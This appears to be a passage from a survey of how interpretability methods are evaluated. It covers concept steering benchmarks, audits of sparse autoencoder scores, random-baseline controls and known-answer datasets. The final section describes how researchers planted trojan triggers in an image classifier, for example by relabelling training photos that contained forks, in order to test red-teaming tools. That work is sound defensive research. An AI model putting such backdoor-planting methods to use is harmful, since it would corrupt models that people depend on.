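A single direction suits a concept that is either present or absent, but "animals" includes lions, geckos and salmon. A method could make a model mention animals, but only lions. MAxBench, by Appapogu and colleagues, tests whether a method finds the whole concept. It covers animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days of the week and years.

For each value, such as Egypt, GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences that end with it, like "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is Egypt." The researchers removed the last word and recorded the activation just before it. They repeated most of the comparison on ten incomplete versions of the data. Some versions of the animal data, for example, left out a whole category, such as reptiles, and others left out individual animals.

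The ten methods assume five kinds of shape:

- Two methods, DiffMean-r1 and ReFT-r1, look for a single direction.
- The SAE method combines the directions of several latents.
- Five methods look for an affine subspace, a flat region that need not pass through zero.
- A mixture of factor analysers (MFA) divides activation space into many cloud-shaped regions and selects one of them.
- Spline fitting draws a smooth curve through ordered values, such as the days of the week.

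An affine subspace consists of all points

$$p = Lq + b,$$

where the columns of $L$ are directions, $q$ says how far to move along each one, and $b$ is the offset. Appapogu and colleagues set $b$ to the average activation for the concept. In two dimensions, suppose three animals have the activations (9, 1), (10, 2) and (11, 3). They vary along the direction (1, 1), and their average is (10, 2). A line in that direction through the average contains all three animals. A line in the same direction through zero never comes closer than 5.7 to any of them.

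The test samples random points from the recovered region and inserts them into the model. With $s$ for a sampled point, the new activation is

$$h' = (1 - \alpha)h + \alpha s .$$

The strength $\alpha$ shrinks as the answer gets longer, so the model can return to the original instruction. The researchers draw 30 points for each of five test instructions, and a language model judges the answers.

A region is exclusive if it contains only the target concept. The test measures this by whether the answers mention the concept naturally, on AxBench's scale from 0 to 2. A region is complete if it covers the whole concept, which the test measures by the variety of answers. The diversity score adds two entropies, one for individual values, such as lion or salmon, and one for categories, such as mammals or fish. Days and years have no categories, so the first entropy counts twice. If an even spread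 over all six animal categories scores 1, an even split between only mammals and birds would score log 2 / log 6, or 0.39.

The MAxBench score is the harmonic mean of the scores for concept, diversity, fluency and instruction-following. The table gives averages over the concepts. Spline fitting is missing from the table because the researchers used it mainly for the concept of days.

| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen-3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
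|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.61 | 1.71 | 1.75 |
| Difference in means (affine) | 1.59 | 1.26 | 1.22 | 1.45 |
| Factor analysis (affine) | 1.58 | 1.25 | 1.23 | 1.45 |
| Principal component analysis (affine) | 1.58 | 1.24 | 1.18 | 1.44 |
| Schatten probe (affine) | 1.56 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.38 |
| Linear probe (affine) | 1.54 | 1.24 | 1.17 | 1.35 |
| MFA | 1.40 | 1.30 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| SAE | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
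| DiffMean-r1 | 1.04 | 0.74 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1.02 |
| Random points around the average | 1.39 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.63 |

All five affine methods beat the single directions and the SAE on every model, though their lead over the SAE on Llama is small. The five are too close to rank, because their scores vary much more between concepts and versions of the data than between methods.

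Much of the affine methods' advantage comes from the offset. When Appapogu and colleagues set $b$ to zero, the scores fell on all four models. Single directions and SAEs had no offset, which makes the comparison less fair, so their low scores don't show that they found the wrong directions. The number of directions mattered less, and on Gemma-3-1B, affine methods with one direction did nearly as well as those with 16.

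The table's last row comes from a control that keeps the average but ignores the recovered directions, spreading the points equally in all directions. On Gemma-3-1B, it came close to the affine methods and its diversity score of 1.53 was as high as theirs, so the variety of answers on that model can't come from the recovered directions. The average may lead the model to produce an animal's name, with later layers determining which animal. That could also explain how factor analysis produced about 72 mentions of animals absent from the training examples.

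On the other three models, the control did badly, so the directions matter there too. It failed partly because the text broke down, with fluency falling to 0.64 on Llama and 0.27 on Qwen. Spreading points in all directions probably produces activations that never otherwise occur in the model. Inserting the average without random movement would test the offset more cleanly.

For days of the week, spline fitting, which uses a curve suited to the concept, scored 1.93 on Gemma-3-27B, ahead of prompting at 1.87. On Llama it scored 1.71, below prompting and all five affine methods. Spline fitting requires the order of the values as input, and it did worse when the researchers left out some of the days.

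### What does losing to prompting show?

No method in MAxBench consistently beat prompting. For someone who only wants a text about animals, prompting is the better choice because it gives better results and needs no access to the activations. The gap may grow as models improve. In AxBench, the score for prompting rose from about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the score for ReFT-r1 fell slightly. Steering might still help where users can get around a prompt. Wu and colleagues give this as one reason for studying steering, but neither benchmark tests it.

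The result is weaker evidence of whether a method found the concept. A prompt gives the model a request without locating a representation, and the model may carry out that request using the very representation researchers are looking for. Jørgensen and Hansen add that prompting is hard to match because developers train these models to follow instructions. Prompting's score therefore depends on how well a model follows requests, which has no bearing on where it represents animals. The results for Gemma-3-1B support their explanation, because that model often didn't mention the concept when asked, and every affine method beat prompting on it.

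A direction that is correct for detecting a concept can be wrong for steering. Suppose baseball adds (1, 0) to an activation, and an unrelated feature adds varying amounts of (1, 1). The best detector subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the unrelated feature, so its direction is (1, −1). But adding (1, −1) to an activation adds two units of baseball and removes one unit of the unrelated feature. This could be why the linear probe in AxBench was so good at detection and so bad at steering.

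Comparisons between methods that change the model in the same way are more informative. Difference in means and the SAEs both add one direction at the same layer of the same model. Difference in means steered better, even when researchers chose the SAE latents using the same training texts. This suggests that the typical SAE direction in AxBench matched its concept less well. The Stack Exchange results show that other latents steer well, so how well SAEs perform depends heavily on which latents researchers select.

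## Can the benchmark scores themselves be trusted?

Every comparison of methods so far depends on the scores used. A good score is reliable, meaning the same method gets nearly the same result when researchers repeat the test. It is also valid, meaning it rises and falls with the quality researchers want to measure.

Rating extraction methods by the number of letters in their names would give perfectly reliable scores that have nothing to do with concepts. Comparing each method's masks with careful outlines on one randomly chosen photograph would give a valid measure of location if averaged over many photographs, but any single result would depend mostly on which photograph was chosen.

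*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example of a score that is reliable without being valid. The paper examines two ways to rate heat maps, Deletion and Insertion. Deletion replaces the pixels that a heat map ranks highest and measures how fast the network's output falls. Insertion starts from a picture made only of replacement pixels and restores the highest-ranked original pixels first. Under Deletion, the ranking of more than 15 heat-map methods depended heavily on the replacement used, such as noise or a single colour. The ranking was much more stable under Insertion, but 80% of the score came from pictures very unlike the network's training data, so it may reveal little about how the network handles ordinary pictures.

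### Noise between runs

In May 2026, David Chanin, a co-creator of SynthSAEBench, published *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit of six SAEBench scores. Two of them, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), measure how deleting latents affects a classifier. Another, sae-probes, is a newer version of the probing test with 113 datasets instead of five.

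Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed. Any difference between runs therefore came from the test. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs tested once each must differ by at least

$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is significant at the 5% level. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores are noisy, and 2.78 is the cut-off when only five runs are available to estimate the noise.

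| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Original probing test, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents deleted | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
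| TPP, 10 latents deleted | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

At TPP's usual setting of ten deleted latents, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself. These thresholds are only a guide for other SAEs, because the noise varied by up to a factor of two across the four Chanin tested.

Training adds more variation. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, with three random seeds each, and recorded 34 scores during training. Only seven scores showed a clear difference between variants: four measures of reconstruction or of how many latents ever fire, sae-probes with one or five latents, and the overall RAVEL score. In the original probing test with one latent, a different variant won with each seed. The variants might be almost equally good at representing concepts, in which case failing to separate them isn't a flaw in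 a score. Even so, if a researcher trained each variant once and picked the winner by the original probing test, the choice would depend mostly on the random seed.

### Checking scores against known features

A repeatable score may still measure the wrong thing. To check validity, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench's artificial activations, using five SAE types at seven levels of sparsity. Since the true features are known, so is the quality of each SAE. Chanin then built artificial versions of three tests:

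- For probing, 92 yes-or-no tasks asked whether a feature, or a combination such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098", was active.
- For TPP, groups of four related features took the place of four professions.
- For SCR, pairs of features took the place of a profession and a gender.

A valid score should rank the SAEs in roughly the same order as at least one measure of their true quality. The two measures were MCC, which assesses the directions, and F1, which assesses when latents are active. The table gives the rank correlations for features that the SAEs had enough latents to represent.

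| Test | Latents used or deleted | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Probing, combinations | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Probing passed, but its scores hit a ceiling. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE got more than 99% of the single-feature answers right, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing can therefore identify a poor SAE but is little help in telling good ones apart.

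TPP failed at its usual setting. Chanin also ran it on rarer features that the SAEs had too few latents to represent. TPP's correlation with MCC was higher on these features (0.42) than on those the SAEs could represent (−0.03), even though scores on the rarer features should be a poor measure of an SAE's quality.

SCR looks acceptable when it deletes ten latents, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true directions and activations. With 500 deletions, better SAEs tended to score worse. This may be because a perfect SAE stores the misleading cue in a single latent, so the other 499 deletions can only remove information that the classifier needs. A poor SAE may spread the cue over many latents and score higher when they are all deleted.

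The two deletion tests, SCR and TPP, also gave odd results on Gemma-2-2B. Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens and tested them during training. With 500 deletions, SCR and TPP scores fell as training continued. SCR also fell at its usual setting for two of the four SAEs. It is more likely that the two tests are flawed than that training made the SAEs' features worse, because scores on sae-probes, automated interpretability and RAVEL overall all rose.

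Chanin recommends dropping both and calls sae-probes the most reliable of the six. The evidence for its validity is indirect, because nobody can run its 113 text datasets on synthetic activations.

Matryoshka SAEs removed spurious correlations better than other SAEs when Karvonen et al. measured this with SCR, but that result is now weaker evidence in their favour. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that other SAEBench results still favour Matryoshka, including those on feature absorption, which the audit didn't examine. The survey recommends reporting each score separately, with its uncertainty. Since the audit, Vafaii and colleagues have reported results on 113 probing tasks and RAVEL, averaged over five training seeds, but *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), published three months after the audit, still used SCR and TPP.

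### Partly random sparse autoencoders

Three months before the audit, Korznikov and colleagues had challenged SAE scores in another way. Their synthetic test, described earlier, showed that explained variance can be a poor guide to feature recovery. Even when all features were equally common, BatchTopK and JumpReLU explained 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. With a realistic mix of common and rare features, the few they found were almost all common ones. TopK did much better, so not every type of SAE fails this way.

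The researchers then tested whether scores on real language models could be just as misleading. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each latent adds to the reconstruction. They trained three kinds of SAE with one part restricted:

- With a frozen decoder, the directions are random and never change, and only the encoder learns.
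- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.
- With a frozen encoder, random directions determine what each latent responds to, and training sets only the thresholds and the decoder.

If ordinary SAEs score well because they learn meaningful features, they should clearly beat all three. These are the results for BatchTopK on one layer of Gemma-2-2B:

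| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

In automated interpretability, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the size of the dictionary inflates the probing scores, because some of its 73,728 latents will match a label by chance.

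No single baseline matched the trained SAEs on every score. The match reported in the paper's summary comes from comparing the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each score. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Each comparison used only three seeds, so the non-significant results are weak evidence that the baselines and trained SAEs performed equally well.

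The near-ties on RAVEL also need careful interpretation. On the second Gemma layer and on Llama, trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53 and the baselines scored 0.48 to 0.52. A method that changes nothing scores 0.5, so the trained SAEs barely succeeded on those layers, and a baseline could nearly tie with them without succeeding at all.

The baselines also learn more than the word "random" suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has almost no chance of being able to align with a given concept. But it can still move a long way towards one. If $r$ is the random starting direction and $d$ is a concept's direction at right angles to it, the SAE may learn

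$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,d,$$

which stays within the limit and has a cosine of 0.6 with the concept. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a truly random direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the researchers tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which still allows a cosine of 0.31 with the concept, the RAVEL score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681.

Chanin later tested two altered copies of a trained SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One had random weights and a threshold that kept the usual number of latents active. The other kept the trained encoder but shuffled the decoder's directions, so that a "baseball" latent might add the direction for "Tuesday".

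| SAE | sae-probes | Automated interpretability | RAVEL | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.208 | 0.046 |
| Random weights | 0.745 | 0.694 | 0.291 | −0.002 | 0.002 |
| Shuffled directions | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.290 | −0.002 | 0.004 |

The fully random copy did clearly worse on nearly every score, so the close results of Korznikov and colleagues probably depend on the parts they left trainable. The random copy's probing accuracy of 0.745 would still look respectable compared with guessing.

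Shuffling the directions among latents had no effect on probing or automated interpretability scores, because both tests use only the encoder. An SAE can therefore get a top score on sae-probes, the audit's preferred test, even when almost every direction in its dictionary belongs to the wrong latent. RAVEL detected the problem, as did SCR, despite its other faults.

In a revised version of their paper, Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs themselves. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new type of SAE also train the three baselines and report the gap between the new SAE and the baselines on each score.

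### Later uses of random baselines

Other researchers have since adopted similar controls. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) applies the criticism to evaluations of SAEs that are supposed to stop language models from revealing personal information. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which uses SAE features to examine predictions about clinical trials, compares the features with neurons and random directions. The SAE features generally scored higher, but the three were indistinguishable on one measure, which checks whether a feature is active on passages written to match its name. Neurons and random directions did well on this measure because they are active on almost any text. Even on passages written for a different feature's name, they scored 36% to 66%, while the SAE features scored 2% to 4%.

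Random dictionaries also help in judging whether two training runs found the same directions. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on a small network that does arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), when directions from separate runs were no more alike than those of random dictionaries. Their similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, 2.44 times the random level. The random level was therefore about 0.30, which could be mistaken for partial agreement without random dictionaries for comparison. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* likewise found that reconstruction can appear converged while the similarity between runs is within 1.5% of the random level.

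### Controls for image methods

Random directions also work as a control for image networks. Bau and colleagues, for example, replaced a layer's units with random mixtures of those units. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) used benchmarks based on CUB and COCO to check whether several scores distinguish trained SAEs from random activations and an untrained SAE. One of these scores, CKNNA, measures whether two representations have the same inputs as close neighbours. It was lower for random activations, as it should be, but higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues compared features from trained and random SAEs on the image model CLIP by eye. In two of the four layers, some trained features were clearer than random ones, but in the other two, many were just as hard to interpret.

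A second control is to run the method on a network with random weights, whose activations still depend on the input. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on random language models can get automated interpretability scores close to those for trained models. When Karvonen et al. tried this control on Pythia-1B, most SAEBench scores were higher for the trained model, but TPP was higher for the random one.

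The same could happen with images. In the AB dataset, the B is plain green, so its pixels would probably have distinctive activations even in an untrained network. A clustering method like ECLAD might outline the letter perfectly, but its position score wouldn't measure what the network learned in training.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this control into a significance test, which also applies to concept activation vectors. The researcher runs the method on $B$ networks with fresh random weights and counts how many, $b$, score at least as well as the trained one. The p-value is

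$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + B}.$$

With 99 random networks, of which four match or beat the trained network, $p$ is 5/100, or 0.05.

A third control, for tests of location, is a fixed blob in the centre of every picture. Suppose a dog's body fills the middle 30% of a photograph and the blob covers the middle 25%, all of it on the body. The IoU is 25/30, or 0.83, even though the blob does not depend on the network or the photograph. On the dog's feet, the blob would score close to 0. This control therefore shows which parts of a dataset are easy to find by position alone. A stricter control would score each mask against a different photograph of the same kind of object, which keeps the mask's size and usual position but removes its connection to the photograph being scored.

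### Synthetic data as a test of the score

The SynthSAEBench comparison of SAE types used the known features to rank the methods, while the audit uses them to check the scores. Bad SAEs are as useful as good ones for this check, because a valid score has to tell them apart. The synthetic data also doesn't need to be as realistic for this purpose. If a score ranks a perfect SAE below 11 imperfect ones when the features are known, researchers have little reason to trust it when they are unknown.

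Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, as it is for methods. The check can't cover automated interpretability or RAVEL, which need real language. Its results also depend on the generator. When Chanin changed how often features were active or how much their strengths varied, SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, though each figure comes from only five trained SAEs. The measure of recovery matters too. Korznikov and colleagues, who used a different measure and their own settings, ranked TopK first and Matryoshka last of four SAE types on SynthSAEBench's activations. The audit gives good reason to distrust SCR and TPP, but it doesn't establish which SAE is best on a real model.

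## Can known answers be built into realistic material?

The audit of SAE scores could check against known answers only because a program had generated the activations. Researchers have also built known answers into photographs, readable texts and large trained networks. Each design makes a different fact certain but gives up some realism.

| Design | What researchers know for certain | What is less realistic |
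|---|---|---|
| Objects pasted into scenes | Which of two networks depends more on the object | Objects appear in odd places and at odd sizes |
| A concept hidden in a photograph | How the output changes when those pixels change | The altered photograph |
| Concept images made from a prompt | The prompt | The images vary less than photographs do |
| Texts written from a list of concept values | The values, and the model's output for each text | A language model writes the texts |
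| A behaviour planted in a network | What the researchers planted | Special training produces the behaviour |

### Objects pasted into scenes

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of COCO photographs and pasted them into pictures of bedrooms, bamboo forests and other scenes. Their dataset, BAM, combines 10 objects with 10 scenes and has 1,000 images of each pair, or 100,000 in all. They placed the objects at random positions and left out any scene that already contained one of the ten objects.

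They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, using the same images. Every object is equally common in every scene, so a dog gives no clue to whether the scene is a bedroom. The dog should therefore matter to the object network and hardly at all to the scene network. Yang and Kim checked this by removing one part of each image:

| Test images | Accuracy of the object network | Accuracy of the scene network |
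|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy, so each network depends almost entirely on the part it was meant to use. The ECLAD test had to assume this about its networks.

The dog should be more important to the object network than to the scene network, but the design doesn't determine how important it should be to either. Yang and Kim therefore score a method by subtracting its rating of the dog in the scene network from its rating in the object network. A method that rates the dog at 0.8 in the object network and 0.3 in the scene network scores 0.5. A method that rates everything at zero scores 0, though it would look perfect if tested on the scene network alone.

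TCAV had the largest difference between the two networks, closely followed by GradCAM, which makes a heat map from the last convolutional layer. Other heat maps changed much less. Guided backpropagation, for example, highlighted the dog's edges whether or not the dog mattered.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained ten scene networks. Every bamboo forest picture contained a dog, as did all pictures of some other scenes, whose number ranged from zero to nine across the networks. When dogs appeared in six scenes or fewer, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points. When they appeared in seven or more, removing it barely changed accuracy. TCAV's scores followed these drops most closely. Since the drops fall into two groups with little pattern within each, the result mainly shows that TCAV's scores can distinguish networks that rely on the dog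 from those that don't.

TCAV had some advantage because Yang and Kim trained its "dog" vector on BAM images. A user with ordinary dog photographs might get a different vector. TCAV also gives one score for a whole class, so the researchers couldn't include it in their tests on single images. In one of those tests, they adjusted a dog's pixels until adding the dog to a scene left the network's output almost unchanged. Most of the heat-map methods still gave the dog's region much more weight in over 80% of images.

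An extraction method that found a "dog" concept in the scene network could be right. Both networks started from a classifier trained on ImageNet, which has many dog breeds, so the scene network may still represent dogs without using that information to classify scenes. BAM can show that a method overrates the importance of such a concept, but not that the network lacks it.

Kim and colleagues had used a similar design in their experiment with captioned photographs. In a review of that work, Yeh and colleagues describe a follow-up in which 50 people judged whether a network relied on the caption or the object. With heat maps, 52% were right, about the rate expected from guessing, while nearly everyone was right with TCAV scores. The task suits TCAV because someone had already named the two possible answers and TCAV gives a number for each.

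### Hiding a concept in a real photograph

Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, start from ordinary photographs and hide one concept at a time. Their method needs only the concept's name, such as "smiling", and works in four steps:

1. SigLIP, a model that can compare pictures with text, picks the 50 photographs that best match the name.
2. The method divides each photograph into square patches and selects those that match the name unusually well, typically about 7% of them.
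3. It covers these patches, choosing among seven fills (including black, white, blur and noise) the one that best removes the concept according to SigLIP.
4. It runs both versions through the classifier and subtracts one output from the other.

If a classifier gives "male" a probability of 0.80 for a smiling face and 0.65 once the mouth is hidden, "smiling" gets a score of 0.15 for that photograph.

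This tests whether the classifier uses a concept, because it measures the output. A probe, by contrast, might detect "smiling" in the activations even if hiding the mouth did not change the prediction.

An unchanged prediction doesn't prove that the classifier ignores the concept, though. Tokas and colleagues also studied PRUE, a network that outlines crop fields from two satellite images, one from planting season and one from harvest. Hiding areas of complex cultivation in either image alone had almost no effect, but hiding them in both had a large effect. The researchers infer that PRUE has learned that these areas look different in the two seasons. A simpler explanation is that either image alone contains enough evidence. Someone who had altered only one image would have concluded that PRUE doesn't use the concept.

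A changed prediction can mislead too. A black patch is unlike anything in an ordinary photograph, so the classifier may react to the patch itself. Black also changes blond hair far more than dark hair. Blurring avoids the black patch but preserves the region's average colour, and a fill that follows an object's outline leaves its shape visible. Even a perfect fill can remove too much, since hiding the mouth to remove a smile also hides any lipstick. Covering part of an image also can't hide concepts without a location, such as lighting.

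The researchers evaluated their method against reference values for how much each concept matters. To get these values, they blacked out the concept in 100 photographs and averaged the change in output. They used existing outlines of the concepts for the CelebA portraits and outlines from a segmentation program for COCO-Stuff. The table gives the range, over three classifiers, of the rank correlation between each method's scores and the reference values.

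| Method | CelebA | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.42 to 0.62 | 0.26 to 0.34 |
| TCAV | 0.19 to 0.32 | 0.03 to 0.12 |
| Post-hoc concept bottleneck (three versions) | 0.14 to 0.29 | 0.02 to 0.21 |

The comparison is partly circular, because the reference values also come from hiding regions. If a classifier reacts to black patches, both sets of numbers will contain the same error. On COCO-Stuff, TCAV was also at a disadvantage because it learned its concepts from Broden images, while Hide and Seek used images from COCO-Stuff itself.

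Tokas and colleagues address the circularity with a planted shortcut. They added a coloured block, with a different colour for each class, to between 0% and 100% of the training images and trained a classifier at each of 11 rates. A classifier can rely less on the rest of the photograph when the block appears more often, so the average importance of real concepts should fall. Hide and Seek's scores followed this pattern closely, with correlations of 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff. TCAV's correlations were 0.27 and −0.42, and neither was significant.

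This is better evidence because the expected answer no longer depends on hiding anything. The test is still easy for a removal method, since a classifier that ignores a photograph's contents will give much the same output whatever is hidden. The test also averages over all concepts, so a method could pass while ranking individual concepts wrongly.

The researchers also found unreliable labels for 27 of the 170 concepts, including "beak", "eye" and "clock", in a version of Broden that other researchers had repackaged as cropped images. They found these by inspecting the concepts that SigLIP recognised worst, so the labels for other concepts may contain errors too.

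### Concept images made from a prompt

Supervised concept methods need example pictures, which a text-to-image model can produce in minutes. In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) tested whether such pictures can replace photographs. They used three generators, each producing 200 images for each of 41 concepts, such as "striped", "leather" and "steeple". They then computed concept vectors in four image classifiers from the generated images and from the real ones.

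The cosine similarity between a concept's two vectors averaged 0.54 to 0.59, depending on the generator. Individual results varied widely. For "cloister", the similarity was 0.89 with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 0.39 with GPT-Image-1.

Astolfi and colleagues call this partial alignment, but it isn't obvious what a good score would be. When Ramaswamy and colleagues compared vectors from two collections of real photographs, the average similarity was only about 0.08. The two studies computed their vectors differently, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. The newer study also used the same negative examples for both vectors, which by itself makes them more alike.

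The evidence is clearer that generated images vary less than photographs. The researchers split each concept's images into separate subsets and computed a vector from each. The vectors from generated images were more similar to each other than those from photographs, at every subset size tested. In CLIP, another model that compares pictures with text, the average similarity between images of one concept was 0.74 for photographs and 0.86 to 0.91 for generated images. A concept vector from generated images may therefore look very stable because the generator keeps producing similar pictures.

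They also used GPT-Image-1 to edit concepts out of real photographs, for example by removing the grass around a golf ball. The concept's importance score fell by an average of 0.031 with vectors from photographs, but by only 0.013 to 0.016 with vectors from generated images. The edits seem to have removed things that the classifiers used, because the probability of the right class tended to fall most where the importance score did (a rank correlation of 0.66).

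An edited photograph has no blacked-out area, but there is no record of what else the editor changed. The editor is prompted to keep everything else as similar as possible. This is hard for some concepts, as when one of the edits removes "sphere" from a golf ball.

### Texts written from a causal model

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) generates pairs of texts that differ in a chosen concept, because a concept such as "work experience" may be spread over many sentences of a job application and so can't be blacked out. It starts from a structural causal model, a set of rules in which each concept's value depends on the concepts that influence it and on random noise. In the rules for job applicants, gender affects education and work experience, which affect how well qualified the applicant is.

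GPT-4o then writes a personal statement from the concept values. To make the statements more varied and lifelike, it also gets a persona and a template based on a real statement. To make the second text of a pair, the researchers go through three steps:

1. Keep the noise, the persona and the template the same.
2. Change one concept, such as gender.
3. Recalculate every concept that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again without any randomness.

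Let $x$ be the original text, $x'$ the new one and $f$ the model that someone wants to explain. The effect of the change is

$$f(x') - f(x).$$

For example, if the model's probability for "outstanding" falls from 0.60 to 0.45, the effect is −0.15. An explanation method has to estimate this number without access to $x'$.

The benchmark has 3,247 such pairs, with texts averaging more than 300 words. It covers job applications, interviews with nurses about violence at work, and forum posts about symptoms. Toker and colleagues tested explanations of five language models. A perfect method has an error distance of 0. Order-faithfulness is the share of cases where a method correctly identifies which of two changes raises a prediction more, so guessing would score about 0.5.

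| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, with an encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching, by predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching, by general similarity of meaning | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| New text written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept from the activations | 0.65 | 0.46 |

(Matching searches a set of existing texts for a similar one that has the new concept value. The researchers tested erasure only on symptoms and only on models with accessible activations.)

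The best method did especially well on DeBERTa, a small model trained on the benchmark's own data. Its error was 0.16 there, compared with 0.48 on GPT-4o. The method relies on a small model trained for the same task, which is probably much more like DeBERTa than like GPT-4o.

The ranking was reversed on an older benchmark called CEBaB, where texts written by a language model beat matching. CEBaB contains short restaurant reviews and changed versions written by people. Toker and colleagues suggest that people and language models both make small edits, so their texts naturally agree. CEBaB therefore measures the effect of rewording a text. LIBERTy instead measures the effect of the applicant having been a different person from the start. Changing an applicant's gender can also change the applicant's education, which a small edit would miss.

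This may not be the whole explanation, because the language model's prompt allowed such knock-on changes. Matching also has an advantage in LIBERTy, since its candidates come from the same generator as the right answers.

The causal rules don't have to be true of real applicants, because the test concerns the model. Under the rules, changing an applicant's age has an average effect of 0.91 on the qualification label (measured as the total change in the class probabilities). GPT-4o's predictions changed by only 0.36, so a faithful explanation of GPT-4o has to reflect the smaller number.

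The outputs for a pair of texts are known exactly. But GPT-4o may change other wording when it rewrites a text, and LIBERTy counts any resulting difference in output as an effect of the concept. Human annotators judged the texts fluent and found that the pairs differed in the intended concept, so large errors of this kind are unlikely.

LIBERTy also gives the methods a list of concepts and tests only how well they estimate the concepts' effects, not whether they can discover the concepts or locate them in the activations. ConceptSHAP, combined with TCAV, did poorly even with the list. For one model that predicts violence at work, it ranked gender, race and seniority highest, but the concepts with the largest effects were gender, department and age.

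### Planted triggers in image classifiers

Researchers can also put the known answer into the network itself. A trojan is a flaw that someone plants during training, so that a particular trigger produces a particular wrong output. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 in an ImageNet classifier, four of each type:

| Type of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
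|---|---|---|
| Patch added to the image | A smiley makes any picture a "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| Style of the whole image | Jelly-bean texture makes a piggy bank a "ruler" | 82% to 100% |
| Object naturally in the photograph | A fork makes any picture a "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

To plant the fork trigger, they changed the label to "cicada" on some training photographs that happened to contain a fork, about one in every 1,500 training images. Planting all 12 triggers lowered the network's ordinary accuracy by 2.9 percentage points.

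They first tried 16 heat-map methods on pictures that contained a patch. Most did not reliably highlight the patch better than a simple edge detector. They then tested nine methods that need no pictures of the trigger and instead create or assemble images to provoke the wrong output. For each method, 100 people looked at the results and chose the trigger from eight options. With the best method, people chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing. None of the methods was generally successful with the style triggers.

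*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest that used the same network. The organisers had kept four more of the network's triggers secret, all natural objects: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries identified all four.

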